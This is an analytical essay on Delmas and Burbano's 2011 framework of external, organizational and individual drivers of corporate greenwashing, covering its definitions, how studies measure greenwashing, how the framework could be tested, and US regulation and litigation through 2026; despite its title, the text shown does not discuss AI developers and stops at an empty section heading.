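# The external, organizational and individual drivers of greenwashing, and how they apply to frontier AI developers

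## What the 2011 framework says

Greenwashing means giving people a better impression of a company's or product's environmental record than the facts support. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word in the 1980s after staying at a hotel that asked guests to reuse their towels for ecological reasons but had no real environmental strategy (Forliano, Battisti and colleagues, *Mapping the greenwashing research landscape*, 2025). In the same period, the oil company Chevron ran its famous "People Do" advertisements, which showed a grizzly bear settling down to hibernate and a turtle swimming around a disused oil platform (Bowen, *After greenwashing*, 2014). In the late 1980s, Chevron's environmental reputation rose relative to that of other oil companies among consumers in the areas where the advertisements ran.

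By 2009 the market for green products and services was worth an estimated $230 billion, and more than three quarters of S&P 500 companies had web pages about their environmental and social record. British newspapers were publishing over two hundred articles a year that mentioned greenwashing. Magali Delmas, a management professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Vanessa Burbano, then a doctoral student there, asked why companies took the risk when campaigners and courts sometimes punished them for it. Honda, for example, had settled a class action over its claims about a hybrid car's fuel efficiency.

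In *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, Delmas and Burbano (2011) list "drivers", or conditions that make a company with a poor environmental record more likely to speak well of it. They sort the drivers into three levels: external (outside the company), organizational (in its structure and culture) and individual (in its managers' thinking). Forliano and colleagues call the paper seminal, and later reviews of the field still start from these levels.

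### The definition and the four kinds of firm

The paper gives two definitions of greenwashing. The first, from the environmental marketing firm TerraChoice, is misleading consumers about a company's environmental practices or a product's environmental benefits. The second, which the analysis uses, is the combination of poor environmental performance and positive communication about that performance.

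Delmas and Burbano give one firm-level and one product-level example of greenwashing. General Electric advertised its environmental work in its "Ecomagination" campaign while lobbying against new clean-air requirements from the US Environmental Protection Agency. LG Electronics sold refrigerators with the Energy Star label, a government-backed mark of energy efficiency, but ten of the certified models had wrong energy figures on their labels and did not meet the standard.

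Neither example fits the intersection definition very neatly. Lobbying is a political act and is little direct evidence of General Electric's emissions, and ten bad refrigerators do not make LG as a whole a poor environmental performer. A company can also meet one definition without meeting the other. A heavy polluter that accurately advertises its one clean product line combines poor performance with positive communication, yet it may mislead nobody. A company that exaggerates an excellent record does mislead people, but it falls outside the intersection definition.

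Delmas and Burbano classify firms by their environmental performance, as "brown" (poor) or "green" (good), and by whether they talk about the environment.

| | Bad environmental performance | Good environmental performance |
|---|---|---|
| Positive communication | Greenwashing firm | Vocal green firm |
| No communication | Silent brown firm | Silent green firm |

A vocal green firm can become a greenwasher by letting its environmental performance slip while still making positive claims about it, and a silent brown firm can become one by starting to make such claims. The framework's drivers concern only the second case.

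Delmas and Burbano acknowledge that performance and communication are matters of degree, and that they split each in two for simplicity. Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The Means and End of Greenwash*, think this simplification loses too much. The definition assumes that one can add up everything a company does to the environment and call the total good or bad, and then do the same for everything it says. Their criticism is fair, and it applies most to companies like General Electric, which have many businesses and many kinds of pollution. A single refrigerator with one efficiency standard is easy to classify. Lyon and Montgomery prefer to define greenwashing as any communication that misleads people into overly positive beliefs about an organization's environmental performance, practices or products.

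The table also has no cell for a brown firm that admits its poor environmental record. Communication in the table runs from silence to praise, because Delmas and Burbano reason that no such firm would gain by speaking badly of itself. Yet they later commend companies for doing roughly that. The clothing company Patagonia publishes "the bad" along with "the good" about its products' supply chains, and in 2008 the chief executive of Wal-Mart told an audience, "We're not green." Delmas and Burbano also cite research in which disclosure improved a company's standing even when it revealed liabilities.

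### The twelve drivers and where they came from

Delmas and Burbano reasoned about greenwashing from existing findings in management, strategy, sociology and psychology on how firms and people behave, and collected no new data. Their second figure shows the result as twelve boxes feeding into greenwashing.

Two of the external drivers come from outside the market. The first is lax and uncertain regulation. Companies expect little punishment for misleading claims and cannot predict which claims will bring a charge. The second is monitoring by activists, non-governmental organizations (NGOs) and the media. Monitoring mostly discourages greenwashing, since the threat of exposure probably stops some firms with poor environmental performance from making green claims. Greenwashing is therefore more likely where monitoring is weak.

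Three more external drivers come from the market. Consumer demand for green products gives a brown firm a reason to look green, and so does investor demand, because it affects the firm's access to capital. Competitive pressure makes firms fear falling behind rivals that already advertise their environmental virtues, because organizations tend to copy similar organizations they consider successful.

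Among the organizational drivers, firm characteristics such as size, industry and profitability affect how much a firm gains from green claims and how much it loses if exposed. A large consumer brand attracts more customers with such claims, but also more campaigners. Incentive structure and culture is another driver. It includes rewards for hitting marketing quotas, which tempt staff to skip checking their claims, and the firm's ethical climate, meaning the shared view of what conduct is expected. Delmas and Burbano predict more greenwashing where that climate is egoistic, meaning that company norms favour self-interest over general welfare or principle.

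Poor communication within a firm can lead marketing to overstate a product's merits because nobody in product development corrects the claim. Organizational inertia, the persistence of old structures and routines, creates a delay between a leader's announcement of a green change and the change itself. The framework predicts more inertia in large, old firms.

The remaining three boxes cover managers' psychology. Optimistic bias leads managers to overestimate the rewards of green claims and underestimate the chance of being caught. Narrow decision framing means making a decision in isolation, so a manager approves a claim without considering what it will take to honour it or how it may later affect the firm's reputation. Hyperbolic discounting means being much more impatient about the near future than about the distant future, so a manager makes a green claim now, intends to bear the cost later,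 and backs out when the time comes.

The predictions are usually derived in the same way. For ethical climate, earlier studies found unethical behaviour more often in organizations with egoistic climates, and greenwashing is a kind of unethical behaviour, so brown firms with egoistic climates should greenwash more. Some of the wording makes clear that these are inferences. The point about internal communication begins with "we can hypothesize", and the point about managers' biases with "we can infer". Burbano's dissertation, *Three Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility* (2015), which reprints the paper as a chapter, likewise describes the framework as one that she and Delmas "propose".

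Findings from one setting support a claim about another only to the extent that the two are similar, and the similarity varies a lot across the list of drivers. A marketing quota for green messages is very close to the financial targets that earlier researchers had tied to misconduct. The work on hyperbolic discounting is a weaker match, because it dealt with temptation, procrastination and household saving, while a company's environmental claims often pass through several departments before publication. Delmas and Burbano give cases for the drivers, but mostly to illustrate how a mechanism might work.

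### Regulation as a cause behind the other causes

Of the twelve boxes, Delmas and Burbano call the regulatory environment the key driver. They argue that it acts directly, because a company that expects no penalty has less reason to avoid greenwashing, and indirectly, through the other levels. They are more explicit about the indirect effect in the pre-publication version of the paper, where they name the market, organizational and individual drivers as channels.

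Without mandatory, audited disclosure, consumers and investors cannot easily tell false claims from true ones, so a firm with poor environmental performance can be rewarded as if it were green. Campaigners can damage a company's reputation, but exposure would deter companies more if it had legal consequences. Managers have little reason to fix bad incentives or make product teams talk to the marketing department when no regulator will penalize misleading claims. Uncertainty about enforcement also gives biases more influence on decisions, according to the psychology research the paper cites.

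Delmas and Burbano's argument that regulation is an indirect driver covers only some of the other drivers. They explain how regulation acts through consumers and investors, but not through competitive pressure. Firm characteristics seem to affect how much regulation matters, rather than the reverse, since a profitable company can absorb a fine more easily than a struggling one. They cover inertia only in a general remark about organizational tendencies. It is hard to see why a stricter advertising rule would make a large old company quicker to change, although it might well make the company slower to announce changes.

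*The Drivers of Greenwashing* warns that if greenwashing goes unpunished for long enough, consumers will grow cynical and the market for green products will erode. The paper does not follow this through, but consumer demand is itself one of the drivers, so its reasoning implies that lax regulation encourages greenwashing in the short run and eventually weakens one of the reasons for doing it.

Delmas and Burbano think enforced regulation would be the most direct remedy for greenwashing, but in 2011 they considered it unlikely soon, so tougher law is not their main recommendation. There was no agreement on what counts as green behaviour or how to use words such as "biodegradable", and strict rules might discourage companies from making helpful claims. US federal rules at the time covered only claims about products and services, so they did not apply to a campaign about a whole company, like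 General Electric's.

Most of their recommendations therefore aim to weaken the drivers by other means. They want policymakers to require annual disclosure of each firm's environmental performance and to verify it, because unaudited disclosure would give companies another place to exaggerate. They ask the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to state more clearly which claims it will pursue. They want NGOs to gather the disclosed data, publicize offenders and coordinate better, since competing websites confuse consumers. They advise managers to centralize decisions about environmental claims, set rules for passing performance data to public relations staff, train employees, stop counting green messages as an achievement and reward people who spot false ones.

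According to its title, the table of recommendations aims to decrease positive communication by brown firms. By that measure, a company that cancels its campaign but pollutes as much as before counts as a success, because it has moved from the greenwashing category to the silent brown one. "The Drivers of Greenwashing" also describes a better outcome, in which the firm improves its environmental performance and becomes a vocal green firm, and predicts that public data will push poor performers in that direction. But its account of the drivers does not cover that change.

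### Holding performance fixed

Delmas and Burbano take a firm's environmental performance as given and explain only what the firm says about it. They do so partly because other researchers had already studied what makes companies clean or dirty, while little work existed on why companies talk about their performance. Holding performance fixed also makes the problem easier to handle. And because a company can change its advertising much faster than its factories, a manager deciding on a campaign faces a more or less settled record.

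For most of the drivers, it is reasonable to assume that a firm's environmental performance is fixed. Customer demand, a rival's advertisements, a bonus tied to green press releases, or mistaken confidence that nobody will check can each lead a silent brown firm to start making green claims without changing its emissions.

Inertia is different because it explains a firm's performance, which Delmas and Burbano set aside, rather than what the firm says. Their example is Bob Dudley, who became chief executive of BP after the explosion at the company's Macondo well in 2010. The press criticized him for doing little but talk about improving safety. Delmas and Burbano suggest that he may have intended real change and that the organization moved more slowly than he expected. They offer this only as a possibility, and the case concerns safety more than environmental performance. If they are right,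 inertia explains why BP's conduct failed to catch up with Dudley's words, but not why he spoke.

Hyperbolic discounting has the same problem. A manager announces a green programme today and plans to pay for it next year. Next year the cost is immediate again, so the manager postpones it again. Take away the possibility of improvement and there is nothing left to postpone. One version of narrow framing, in which a manager makes a claim without thinking about how to fulfil it, also needs a future in which the firm could have fulfilled it. (The other version, in which the manager forgets about reputational damage, does not.)

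Inertia and procrastination keep a company in the greenwashing cell of the two-by-two table when it would otherwise have improved its performance and moved out of it. The framework treats performance as fixed because a campaign takes much less time than a clean-up, but these two mechanisms delay improvement over the longer period that this assumption excludes.

Later work gives more reason to doubt that firms' environmental performance is independent of what they say about it. *No End in Sight?* (Montgomery, Lyon and Barg, 2023) reviews research suggesting that the ability to greenwash can encourage brown firms to invest more in greener operations and discourage green firms from doing so. Some companies may greenwash at first and then come under pressure to make their claims true as norms of transparency tighten, so an early exaggeration might eventually raise performance.

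The same review describes "futurewashing", in which companies make promises about later action. The standard example is a pledge to reach net zero carbon emissions by some distant year. No one can check such a pledge against the company's present performance, and it can give a polluter more time. The 2011 table compares a company's current record with its current statements, so it would put a sincere pledge and a cynical one from the same polluter in the same cell, and only the company's later conduct could distinguish them.

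The obvious solution is to stop treating environmental performance as fixed for some of the drivers and treat the framework as an account of the gap between what a firm says and what it does. That gap can widen because the firm claims more or because its conduct falls behind. Organization theorists call a lasting gap of this kind decoupling, whether or not anyone intended it. The framework would then need a theory of environmental performance after all. Bowen points out that Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell's economic model of greenwashing, also from 2011, is similarly incomplete. It explains what firms disclose but leaves their choice of environmental projects to future research.

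### Whether greenwashing requires intent

Dudley's case raises a further question. If he meant what he said, did BP greenwash at all?

Many people would say that greenwashing requires intent. The Oxford definition that Bowen quotes describes greenwash as disinformation spread "so as to present" a responsible public image, and derives the word from whitewash, a deliberate attempt to conceal. Lyon and Maxwell similarly describe selective disclosure of good news, without full disclosure of the bad, "so as to create" an overly positive image. In the Darden School of Business' *Greenwashing in the Eye of the Beholder*, the strategy scholar Michael Lenox says, "Intent is central, and it's very hard to prove intent."

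Forliano and colleagues list an editorial that Bowen wrote with J. Alberto Aragon-Correa among the works that reserve the term "greenwashing" for clear intent to deceive. Bowen's chapter also keeps the word for deliberate cases, but it lists the assumption that greenwashing is deliberate as one of four that limit research on the subject. Bowen suggests that activists like this assumption because they need someone to blame, and academics like it because they study decisions. Many gaps between words and deeds arise without anyone deciding to create them. For example, the bank HSBC committed itself to carbon neutrality in 2005 and gave the claim up in 2011, explaining that the market for carbon offsets had not developed as it expected. Bowen proposes a wider category, "symbolic corporate environmentalism", that includes accidents as well as deceptions. The chapter cites Delmas and Burbano on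 managers' biases and poor implementation as sources of unintended gaps.

Lyon and Montgomery define greenwashing more broadly. They argue that what a claim conveys depends on the audience, and people may read too much into even a carefully worded statement, so greenwashing "need not be deliberate". The law on deceptive advertising similarly looks at what consumers come to believe. CSSN (2021), in a working paper on how to assess greenwashing, includes communications and practices that mislead "intentionally or not". The trade publication Trellis quotes a British study that attributed most greenwash to "ignorance and/or sloppiness rather than malicious intent". If that is right, a definition that requires malice would exclude most greenwashing.

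Delmas and Burbano do not say openly whether greenwashing has to be intentional. They leave intent out of both their definitions, and they use the term "inadvertent greenwashing" for cases where a marketing department overstates a product's environmental benefits through miscommunication. Yet they also write that brown firms "choose to greenwash", and their argument about ethical climate treats greenwashing as unethical conduct.

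The framework can keep all twelve drivers only if greenwashing does not require intent. Poor internal communication produces false claims that the people making them believe, so a test of intent would exclude it. The test would also exclude inertia, at least where the leader was sincere, and would make hyperbolic discounting doubtful, since the manager did plan to keep the promise. Weak penalties, investor demand, marketing quotas and egoistic climates would remain, because they give people reasons to distort the truth or ignore others' distortions.

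A drawback of leaving intent out of the definition is that "greenwashing" then covers both people who know a claim is false and people who believe it, and they call for different treatment. A fine may deter the first group, while the second needs better information from the factory, though the prospect of a fine also gives a company a reason to check what it publishes. Intent is hard to assign to a large organization in any case, because the engineer who knows the true figure and the copywriter who prints the wrong one may never meet. Delmas and Burbano do not report whether anyone at LG knew that the energy figures on its refrigerators were wrong. Whether anyone knew makes no difference under their definition but would decide the case under Lenox's.

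## How greenwashing is measured and what would confirm the framework

Researchers who compare hundreds of companies cannot find out who knew what inside each one, so most of them, like Delmas and Burbano, leave intent aside and look for a mismatch between what a company says and what it does. Whether their results support the 2011 framework depends heavily on how they measure that mismatch.

Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger, in *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, reviewed 111 studies that score individual companies from existing records such as ratings, reports and databases. Seventy-eight of the studies compare what companies communicate with what they do. Twenty-three look only at which facts companies disclose, and nineteen use less common methods, such as a newspaper's list of offenders. (Some studies use more than one measure, so the numbers add up to 120.)

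### Disclosure score minus performance score

The most common measure comes from Yu and colleagues (2020), and 30 of the 111 studies use it. It needs two ratings for each company. Bloomberg's disclosure score measures how much environmental, social and governance (ESG) data the company publishes, and Thomson Reuters' Asset4 score rates its ESG performance.

Yu and colleagues put both ratings on the same scale by subtracting the sample average and dividing by the standard deviation, so 0 means an average company and +1 means one standard deviation above average. They calculate the greenwashing score by subtracting standardized performance from standardized disclosure, and they interpret a positive result as greenwashing.

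Here are three invented companies:

| Firm | Disclosure | Performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | +2.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |

All three firms get the same greenwashing score. Firm A is the kind of company Delmas and Burbano had in mind, a below-average performer that communicates more than most. Firm B performs better than average, so it is not a brown firm in their sense. Firm C is one of the worst performers in the sample but publishes less than the average company, which puts it close to the silent brown firms.

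Suppose firm A cuts its pollution until its performance is average, a score of 0. Its gap falls from 1.5 to 1.0, although its communication has not changed. This is a problem for testing the framework, which holds performance fixed and explains only communication.

The same problem affects regressions. If a researcher uses the same companies and control variables throughout, a driver's estimated effect on the gap equals its effect on disclosure minus its effect on performance. If a new law appears to lower the gap by 0.3, companies may have toned down their communication and polluted as before, or they may have polluted less and communicated as before. Only the first would support the 2011 framework. Researchers can easily distinguish the two by running the regression separately on disclosure and performance and reporting both results.

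Firm A's score can also change when A does nothing at all. If its rivals improve, its standardized performance falls and its gap widens.

I worry even more about what the disclosure score counts. Bloomberg's score rises with the amount of data a company publishes, whether flattering or not. A heavy polluter that publishes its emissions in full therefore looks like a greenwasher, even though the framework is about *positive* communication.

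Lublóy and colleagues want researchers to standardize scores within each industry because disclosure habits and ESG ratings differ between industries, but only two of the 30 studies did so. Yu and colleagues also adjusted the performance score so that each topic had the same weight in both ratings, and only six of the 30 studies mention doing this. Rating agencies also give the same company different scores.

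About half of the 111 studies (55) include social and governance matters as well as environmental ones. Lublóy and colleagues call this mixture "highly problematic", partly because the goals can conflict. For example, a new coal plant pollutes but may supply people with cheap, reliable electricity.

### Share of indicators disclosed

Eleven studies use a measure of selective disclosure by Marquis and colleagues (2016), who took their data from Trucost, an environmental data provider. They calculate the share of relevant indicators that a company discloses, first counting each indicator equally and then weighting each by the estimated cost of the damage associated with it. The measure is the difference between the two shares.

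For example, a company might disclose eight of its ten relevant indicators, but those eight might account for only 20% of its environmental damage. Its score would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is high because the two indicators it leaves out account for the other 80%.

This measure catches a form of deception that the gap score misses. But as Lublóy and colleagues point out, a company that halved every kind of pollution and disclosed the same indicators would keep the same score. Because the measure doesn't include environmental performance, it can't separate brown firms from green ones without a second source of data.

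Ten studies of Chinese companies use a different formula. Researchers list 20 topics that a company should report on and calculate the percentage it leaves out. They also calculate the percentage of reported topics that it covers only in vague, unverifiable terms. The greenwashing score is the geometric mean of the two percentages (the square root of their product).

Among companies that never say anything concrete, that formula gives the lowest greenwashing scores to those that cover the most topics, which is the opposite of what a test of the 2011 framework needs. A company that mentions two of the twenty topics, both vaguely, scores about 95 because it has left out 90% of the topics and been vague about 100% of the rest. A company that writes vaguely about ten topics scores about 71, and one that writes vaguely about all twenty scores 0 because it has left nothing out.

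### Text analysis

Twenty-seven of the 111 studies analyse the content of company reports and compare it with some measure of conduct. The simplest method is to count environmental words as a share of the whole text. This measures how much a company writes about the environment but not what it omits, so a report with a long chapter on recycling can score high without mentioning toxic waste.

Other researchers look at style, on the theory that companies with something to hide write too cheerfully or too obscurely. *Greenwashing in Sustainability Reporting* (2025), a review of 88 studies, reports conflicting results. One study found that multinationals that disclosed little about human rights used more optimistic language. Another looked for companies using tone to obscure their records and found the opposite. Poor performers wrote shorter and less readable reports in one study, and longer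 and less readable reports in another.

The two reviewers treat the measures as complementary and attribute differences between them to the many dimensions of greenwashing, not to measurement error. This seems too generous. If a driver raises one measure and lowers another, researchers could report both results as evidence about "greenwashing", and nobody would know whether the results supported the framework.

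The most convincing text measure, from Kim and Lyon (2015), compares the cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that companies claimed with the cuts they actually made. Both figures measure the same quantity, so researchers don't have to standardize two unrelated ratings. But the method only works for companies that report such cuts.

### Recorded incidents

Only nine of the 120 measures identify actual cases of greenwashing. Lublóy and colleagues call the rest "hypothetical" because those measures identify companies that are more likely to be greenwashing without showing that any of them are.

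The largest source of actual cases is RepRisk, a data company that screens over 100,000 public sources every day and excludes what companies say about themselves. Researchers using its database found 15,039 incidents of misleading communication between 2010 and 2021, of which 9,952 concerned the environment. RepRisk counts an incident as greenwashing when misleading communication coincides with an environmental problem, which is close to the 2011 definition.

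The number of greenwashing cases found depends on the method used to identify them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, found 257 cases when it searched RepRisk's incident descriptions for the word "greenwashing" and 630 when its experts read and classified the descriptions.

A smaller study classified a company as a greenwasher if it had received an official environmental penalty and left it out of its reports. This is about the strongest evidence possible, although it is of little use in countries where the press reports every penalty.

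Incident data are a seriously flawed test of the framework because they include only the greenwashing that somebody noticed. If one country has 100 greenwashing firms and a weak press that exposes 10% of them, and another has 50 such firms and a strong press that exposes 40%, the records will show 10 cases in the first country and 20 in the second. Delmas and Burbano's prediction of more greenwashing where monitoring is weak would be correct in this example, but the incident data would appear to refute it. Forliano and colleagues note that RepRisk reported 35% more greenwashing incidents in 2023 than in 2022. That increase could reflect companies misleading people more often, or journalists and campaigners looking harder.

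### What the reviews conclude

Lublóy and colleagues prefer measures that compare words with conduct, as long as researchers standardize within industries, and they see great potential in RepRisk's data. Bernini, Giuliani and La Rosa (2023) were less hopeful in *Measuring greenwashing*, an earlier review of papers from 1990 to 2022. They found much more theory than data. Most of the measures they found recorded people's perceptions of greenwashing, and only 14 studies calculated a score. They also noted that several papers put "greenwashing" in the title or keywords and then mentioned it only once or twice, which they called academic greenwashing.

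The field has grown quickly since then, and 61 of the 111 studies covered by Lublóy and colleagues appeared after 2022. But Huang, Shi and Jia (2025), in *Greenwashing*, reviewed 180 articles from 58 journals and describe the definitions and measurements as still fragmented.

The Silesian reviewers criticize as an oversimplification studies that treat a poor performer's corporate responsibility report as evidence of greenwashing. They are right if greenwashing means misleading people, since such a report might be honest. But the 2011 framework defines greenwashing as poor performance combined with positive communication, so a study of which poor performers choose to publish reports addresses the framework's question more directly than the popular gap score does. The study would still have to check that the reports are positive.

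### Three claims to test

According to the framework, each driver makes brown firms, meaning those with poor environmental performance, more likely to communicate positively about that performance. A good test would first sort companies by an objective measure of performance, such as emissions reported to a regulator, and then check which poor performers make green claims. The sorting has to come before the driver changes. Otherwise, if a law led half of the brown firms to clean up, they would drop out of the sample, and the researcher would be comparing different companies before and after the law.

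Studying green firms too would help show whether customer demand drives greenwashing in particular or green advertising in general. Demand gives every company a reason to advertise its environmental virtues, so it may raise green claims equally among good and poor environmental performers. Delmas and Burbano could then still say that demand drives greenwashing, but only because some of the companies making green claims are poor performers.

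According to the framework, organizational and individual drivers also change how a company responds to outside pressure. Two companies with the same customers and rivals should behave differently if only one has an egoistic culture or an overconfident chief executive.

Its third claim is that weak regulation makes the other drivers stronger. This is the hardest to test, partly because "stronger" can mean two things.

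### Mediation and moderation

A mediator is a step in a causal chain. For example, weak regulation might lead a company to stop asking its engineers to check advertisements, which might then let false claims through. A moderator changes the size of an effect. For example, if customer demand raised the chance of a green claim by 10 percentage points in a principled company and by 30 points in an egoistic one, ethical climate would moderate the effect of demand.

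Delmas and Burbano describe both mediation and moderation, though their diagram shows neither. Their point that lax rules leave companies little reason to fix internal processes is an example of mediation, since the law changes the company and the company then changes its claims. They also write that organizational features matter in "moderating a firm's reaction to external drivers". Their point about uncertainty and managers' biases is an example of moderation, because uncertainty increases the influence of a bias without changing the bias itself.

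Some drivers can be only a moderator or only a mediator. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, makes sense as a moderator of regulation's effect but hardly as a mediator, because a lax advertising rule is unlikely to make a manager more impatient by temperament. Internal communication could be either.

To test for moderation, a researcher needs companies that differ in both outside pressure and internal features, in enough combinations to compare them. The usual regression is

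claims = a + b × pressure + c × feature + d × (pressure × feature)

and the question is whether *d* differs from zero. Such interactions usually need larger samples than simple effects do.

A test of mediation must show that the law changed first, then the company, then its claims. Suppose that weaker rules reduce the share of companies that check their advertisements from 60% to 40%, and that skipping the check raises the chance of a false claim by 25 percentage points. Through this channel, weaker rules raise the rate of false claims by 0.20 × 25, or 5 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if nothing else caused both the missing checks and the false claims. For example, a company in financial trouble might cut its checking staff and also exaggerate its record.

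Both tests need variation in regulation, and most samples have little of it. Of the 111 studies that Lublóy and colleagues reviewed, 52 cover only Chinese companies, 20 cover only American ones and nine cover one other country each. Companies within one country mostly face the same national law at any given time, so these studies have to rely on changes over time or differences between regions and industries. The other 30 studies are global, but none covers more than 58 countries, so each can compare at most 58 national legal systems at any one time, however many companies it includes.

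Multilevel models deal with this properly. They group companies by country and allow the effect of a driver such as customer demand to differ between countries, so a researcher can test whether the effect is larger where regulation is weak. Covering the whole framework would also mean grouping managers by company and measuring each manager's optimism or impatience, which ESG databases do not record.

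### Studies that span several levels

Few studies test several levels at once, and the ones that exist cover only parts of the framework.

The closest match is *The Dark Side of Environmental Sustainability in Projects*, a study of greenwashing by contractors with data from 586 respondents. It uses the 2011 definition but takes its causes from the fraud triangle, a theory that explains fraud by the pressure and opportunity to commit it and the rationalizations people use to excuse it. The researchers first fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships together. With one exception, pressures, opportunities and rationalizations had positive effects on greenwashing, and rationalization also acted as a mediator.

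The exception was isomorphic pressure, meaning pressure to resemble other organizations. This null result is evidence against Delmas and Burbano, who explain competitive pressure largely by imitation, but one null result among contractors does not settle the question.

The same researchers then used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which gives each case a degree of membership, between 0 and 1, in categories such as "strong pressure" and looks for combinations of conditions that regularly occur with the outcome. They found three combinations that led to greenwashing. The method suits a framework with twelve drivers because the drivers' effects need not be separate and additive, and different combinations can lead to the same outcome. It does not estimate the size of each driver's effect.

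The main reservation is about survey data, which Lublóy and colleagues left out of their review because answers may reflect what people think they ought to say. Questions about excusing bad behaviour seem especially open to this problem. Rationalization is also not one of the twelve drivers, although it has something in common with ethical climate.

Two international studies examine country and company characteristics together. Forliano and colleagues report that, in the study by Marquis and colleagues, poor environmental performers were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries with stronger scrutiny. Scrutiny therefore moderated the link between performance and disclosure, but the study used the indicator-based score, which measures what companies omit, not how positively they speak. Roulet and Touboul (2015) found more greenwashing in countries where people believe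 strongly in competition, and more genuine environmental action where they emphasize individual responsibility. Their measure is questionable, as Lublóy and colleagues point out, because it counts items such as "vision" and "strategy" as substantive action.

The shortage of such studies partly reflects the theories that researchers start from. Forliano and colleagues examined 97 articles and concluded that theories about a company's wider environment dominate. Four such theories make up 50 of the 90 uses of a theory in their table: institutional theory, about the influence of rules and norms (15 uses); signaling theory, about how companies convey qualities that outsiders cannot see (15); legitimacy theory, about winning social approval (12); and stakeholder theory (8). Forliano and colleagues also say that all four apply to organizations and individuals, so the label "wider environment" is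 a little loose.

The theories they classify under individuals are used 22 times, mostly to study how consumers react to green claims and never to study managers' optimism, narrow framing or impatience. Huang and colleagues likewise sort the mediators and moderators in their 180 articles into firm-level and external ones, with no separate category for managers. The Silesian reviewers want researchers to survey managers anonymously and study internal documents, because so much existing work relies on published reports. The individual drivers lack evidence mostly because nobody has tested them so far.

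## Lax and uncertain regulation

Delmas and Burbano give regulation more weight than any other driver of greenwashing. Several governments have changed their rules since the paper came out in 2011, which allows a rough test of this view. Their argument has five steps.

1. The US federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, reaches only claims about products and services.
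2. Even there, the FTC rarely acts. Its website listed 37 environmental cases from 1990 to 2000, none from 2000 to 2009 and five in 2009.
3. The penalties are mild. The FTC first orders the company to stop, and only a company that carries on risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a prison term of up to a year.
4. Companies therefore expect to get away with a misleading claim.
5. Green claims attract customers and investors, so a brown firm does better by making them than by keeping quiet.

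The first three steps describe the law and the public record. Coppolecchia, in a law review article, also calls 2000–2009 a "decade of dormancy" for the FTC. The fourth step is an inference. Delmas and Burbano write that firms "likely perceive" the risk as low, but cite no survey of what firms believed.

The number of cases also has to be compared with the number of offences to show how likely enforcement is. The best evidence on offences in the 2011 paper is TerraChoice's survey of products in 2008 and 2009, which found at least one of the firm's "seven sins of greenwashing" in over 95% of them. Some of those sins, such as vagueness, need not break any law, so the number of offences was smaller. It would have to be many times smaller for five cases a year to seem like a serious threat.

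Green advertising nearly tripled after 2006, towards the end of a decade of little FTC activity. This is consistent with lax regulation encouraging greenwashing, but the market for green products was also growing quickly, so customer demand explains the timing equally well.

### US enforcement in 2026

Federal enforcement is weak again. The FTC's Green Guides, which advise companies on environmental marketing, do not have the force of law, although PolitiFact reported in 2023 that the FTC could seek up to $50,120 per violation of the underlying ban on deception. The FTC last updated the guides in 2012, and the review it launched in 2022 has stalled, according to *It Isn't Easy Being Green* (Greenbaum, 2026), a set of slides for an advertising-law conference.

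In December 2026 the FTC sided with the oil companies in a greenwashing case, as Newsroom America's *FTC Backs Oil and Gas Defendants in D.C. Climate Deception Case* (2026) reported. The District of Columbia is suing ExxonMobil, Shell, BP and Chevron under its own consumer-protection law, which directs judges to give weight to the FTC's reading of what counts as deceptive. In its *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae*, the FTC argues that advertisements about a company's reputation and sustainability are "puffery", praise too vague to mislead a reasonable consumer. It also argues that courts should not add up a company's messages over many years, and that leaving facts out is not deceptive unless the company also stated or implied something misleading.

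If courts accept those arguments, much firm-level greenwashing will be lawful wherever judges follow the FTC. A corporate image campaign like General Electric's "Ecomagination" would be hard to challenge, and so would selective disclosure, which misleads by omission.

States and private plaintiffs have partly filled the gap in federal enforcement. In 2011 no state had stricter rules on green claims than the FTC, but California now has its own standard for "recyclable" and Colorado has one for "compostable". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) finds that state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and environmental groups bring most of the cases, and that federal deregulation has "shifted enforcement to state capitals and courthouses".

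In 2026 a large American company has little to fear from the FTC, but the results of state and local greenwashing suits are hard to predict. That October, a New York appeals court upheld the dismissal of New York City's suit against BP, Exxon and Shell, according to Law360's *Energy Companies' Win In NYC Greenwashing Suit Affirmed*. The Supreme Court is reviewing a case between the oil company Suncor and Boulder County, Colorado, that could affect many other suits under state law.

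### The decision rule

Delmas and Burbano describe the costs and benefits of greenwashing in words, and their reasoning amounts to a simple rule. A brown firm makes a green claim if

gain > chance of being caught × (fine + reputational loss)

A small fine adds almost no deterrence when bad publicity would already cost the firm far more. Suppose a misleading claim would bring in $1 million, and exposure would cost the firm $5 million in lost reputation. With a fine of $10,000, the claim is profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught is below about 20%. Raising the fine to $50,000 barely changes that threshold, but raising it to $10 million lowers it to just under 7%.

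(The rule uses one chance of being caught for both kinds of loss, which is a simplification. Campaigners can embarrass a company that no regulator ever charges.)

Regulation is lax when the expected penalty for a false claim is small. It is uncertain when the firm doesn't know how large that penalty is. Delmas and Burbano usually mention the two together, as if they pushed in the same direction, but uncertainty on its own doesn't make a false claim more attractive. A firm that cares only about averages treats an even chance of facing either a 0% or a 20% risk of punishment the same as a 10% risk. Delmas and Burbano use psychology to link uncertainty to greenwashing, arguing that managers who don't know the odds will guess too favourably.

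A cautious firm, or one whose lawyers make the final decision, will instead assume the worst. How a firm reacts probably depends on the size of the penalty, since few companies will change an advertising campaign over an unknown chance of a $10,000 fine.

Even honest companies can also be unsure what the rules mean. In a straightforward case in 1993, the FTC challenged PerfectData for calling an aerosol "ozone friendly" when it contained ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2009 it charged Kmart over disposable plates labelled "biodegradable". The plates may well have broken down in compost, but the FTC objected that people usually throw them away in places where nothing biodegrades quickly. It conceded that even fruit and vegetables might fail this standard.

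Suppose an honest company would gain $500,000 from a true claim but sees a 10% chance that a regulator will reject its evidence. If the fine is $10,000, the expected cost is $1,000 and the company makes the claim. If the fine is $10 million, the expected cost is $1 million and the company keeps quiet, as does a dishonest competitor with a higher chance of being caught. A severe but vague law can therefore deter true claims as well as false ones.

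### Disclosure under threat of audit

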